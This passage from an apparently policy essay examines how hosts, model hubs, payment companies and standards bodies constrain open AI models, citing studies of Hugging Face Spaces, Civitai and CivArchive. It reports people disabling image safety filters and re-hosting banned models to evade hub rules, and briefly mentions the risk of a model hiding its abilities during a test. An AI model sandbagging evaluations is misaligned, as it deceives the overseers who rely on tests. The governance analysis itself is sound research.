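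Concentrating on hosts makes sense because many businesses will rent access to a model as large as Kimi K3 rather than buy the expensive machines it needs. Hosts currently check little. According to Just Security, Microsoft says in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, and leaves that to the customer. But an attacker could get around checks by hosts by renting machines abroad or using a copy downloaded before the ban.

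The proposal also mixes safety with rivalry between countries. Its tests would cover both a model's resistance to attack and its ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. Weakening China's AI developers is a stated aim, so a Chinese company would have little reason to cooperate. Developers everywhere would more readily accept a test limited to dangerous abilities and safeguards.

### What Hugging Face asks of uploaders

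A hub can reach developers that a regulator can't, because everyone who posts there has to accept its terms. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, raised concerns with Hugging Face after Australians used models from the hub to create child sexual abuse material. Hugging Face then changed its terms to require all account holders worldwide to take steps to minimise the risk that anyone will use their models to make such material or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and fails to act, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million under Australian law.

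The rule is narrow, though. The wording in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* requires these steps before an upload but mentions only the two kinds of material. Z.ai could comply without making its models any better at refusing dangerous biology questions. Hugging Face also has models scanned for malicious code, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, but this protects the person who downloads a model more than anyone that person might harm.

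Enforcement also looks weak. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined popular Spaces, the free demos that let visitors run a model in their browser. Only 3% had code to check the images or videos they produced, and none checked users' requests. Seven of the nine leading image-editing models undressed a person in a test picture when asked.

Bouchaud and Semenzin then set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests but returned only an error message. In a week, the Spaces received 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress or sexualise someone in a picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. These figures cover only one kind of tool on the hub, but they suggest that written terms do little if nobody checks how people use the models.

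### How payment companies changed Civitai

Civitai, a hub for image models, came under much stronger pressure. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found over 34,000 models there for generating pictures of celebrities, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times. In April 2025 payment companies pushed Civitai into banning several kinds of sexual content and making material about real people harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

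Civitai still lost its card processing in May, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported. The same week, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, even harmless ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) explained that potential payment partners required the ban before they would continue talks.

Many users moved to another hub, Tensor.Art, but it faced the same pressure. In July, Tensor.Art restricted sexual and celebrity content, citing card companies and regulators, and switched off the feature for importing models from Civitai, according to Maiberg (2025), in *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. That month, Civitai also blocked British visitors, saying it could not feasibly comply with the UK's Online Safety Act.

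Models also moved after Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied 23,947 image models on eight hubs. Every model openly advertised uses that at least one hub prohibits or restricts. Nearly half of the models they dated to April 2025 appeared on one site, CivArchive, the day after Civitai's change. CivArchive publishes no content policy and links to copies held elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found 997 models that people could still reach through CivArchive after Civitai had removed them.

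New uploads of such models to Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May. This is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because many of the uploads may have complied with Civitai's own rules. Wang and colleagues counted every model that at least one of seven hubs restricts, whether or not Civitai does.

The ban on models of real people seems to have achieved more. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models, and users put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a tenth, though copies may exist elsewhere. A year later, Wang and colleagues found only 935 models openly offering real people's likenesses across all eight hubs.

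The keyword search would have missed most of the copies on Hugging Face because they had names such as "Test model". The low figure therefore shows that the models had become harder to find, not that they had disappeared. A casual user who searches for a celebrity's name may give up, but a determined one can look up the copy on a separate archive site.

Hubs could make it harder to keep copies of banned models online. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of CivArchive's copies to 424 Hugging Face accounts, so removing a few hundred accounts would affect much of the archive. They also recommend that hubs share digital fingerprints of banned models to block further uploads. An uploader can change a file's fingerprint by altering the file slightly, but that takes some effort, and the check would still stop people from copying unaltered files in bulk.

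Payment companies had the leverage that the Nigerian railway's customers lacked, because Civitai couldn't easily replace them and had no government covering its losses. But they were protecting their own reputations, so they pushed out harmless pictures of real people along with abusive ones. They don't appear to have put similar pressure on hubs over models that help with hacking, and they have little leverage over a site that doesn't take card payments.

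### Contributions that stay behind

A careful organisation can leave useful work behind. In November 2024 more than 45 specialists, including people from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, met in San Francisco to map the safety tools available for open models. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, reported that the number of tools was growing fast, but many duplicated one another or didn't work together. These problems matter most to people who run open models, since they have to assemble their own filters.

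A published tool also helps only if people use it. The Safety Checker, a free filter from 2022, blocks explicit images. Wang and colleagues collected models that advertise harmful uses and found the filter in only 45 of the 1,141 complete models, about 4%. Eight of those 45 came with instructions for disabling it. Low use is unsurprising in such models, but Bouchaud and Semenzin chose their demos by popularity and still found such checks in only 3%.

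The effects of filtering training data are harder to undo, and O'Brien and colleagues' code is free to reuse. But each developer still has to decide, as Moonshot did, that filtering is worth it.

Shared test specifications can help outsiders compare developers that belong to different forums, or to none. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into detailed criteria that independent assessors can apply. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes what a good test report should disclose, including the exact system tested, the tools it could use and how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities. These details help readers judge whether a comparison is even, which CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with closed models was not.

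Specifications also need upkeep. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) offers free guidance that any developer can follow. The first version came out in 2023, and the 2025 update added the risk that a model might hide its abilities during a test. A developer who faithfully followed the first version could have missed that risk.

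A departing organisation may therefore do more good by paying for maintenance than by donating a finished tool. Just Security estimates that robust testing at CAISI would cost $60 million a year, less than a thousandth of what Anthropic raised from the public in November 2026. A pooled fund would avoid the conflict of interest that comes with paying an assessor directly.

### Leaving on conditions

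An organisation can keep some influence after it leaves if the others know what would bring it back. Suppose the remaining members of a forum would gain 10 from its return and lose 5 by adopting the rule it wants. They should adopt the rule if they think doing so is more than 50% likely to bring the organisation back. If it left without explanation, they might put the chance at 30% and do nothing. A public promise to return once the rule is in force might raise their estimate to 80%.

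Civitai's potential payment partners required a rule before they would continue talks, and Civitai adopted it within days. The partners had offered nothing beyond those talks, and Maiberg reported in July that Civitai still had no card processor. Other hubs may have concluded that complying brings little reward. Such conditions will keep working only if the organisations that set them have a record of returning when others meet them.

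Public reasons are more useful when they are specific. Meta's complaint that the EU code was legally uncertain and too broad gave the Commission little to act on. The EFF, by contrast, had drafted the promise it wanted from the W3C's members, so its allies still had a text to propose after it resigned.

A member can also withdraw its endorsement from part of a group's work and keep its seat. Signatories to the EU code can opt out of individual chapters, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) reports that Google signed a separate EU code on AI-generated content in July 2026 while warning that more complex regulation could hurt Europe's competitiveness.

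A careful lab could do something similar in an industry forum, staying to receive security warnings but publicly refusing to endorse a weak rule. Outsiders tend to see only the list of members, so the forum could print each objection next to the rule, as courts publish dissenting opinions. Allowing members to opt out also carries a risk, because a careless member can use the same right to drop the most demanding chapter.

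### Which remedies replace a lost critic?

A critic inside a group notices problems and can make someone answer for them. Few of the remedies do both.

| Remedy | Who can object? | Who has to respond? | Replaces voice or limits harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Regulators, whistleblowers and business users | Developers that want European business | Replaces much of it |
| American state laws | Regulators and protected whistleblowers | Large developers | Replaces some of it |
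| Hub rules | Anyone who reports a model | The hub | Mostly limits harm |
| Payment pressure | Payment companies | Hubs that need them | Replaces pressure, but not expertise |
| Public tools and filtered data | Nobody in particular | Nobody | Limits harm |
| Public tests | Anyone who runs them | Nobody, unless buyers or regulators act | Replaces expertise, but not pressure |
| Conditional or partial exit | The member itself | The group, if it values the member | Preserves some voice |

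Public tests and legal powers are much more effective together. King and Lenox, for example, relied on legally required emissions reports. The EU's AI Office can act on similar evidence from independent tests of open-weight models, at least when the developer wants to sell in Europe.

Outside checks work less well for industry forums, because a whistleblower can report a broken law but not a weak rule that everyone agreed to. Forums are therefore where a careful member that stays and publishes its objections is hardest to replace.
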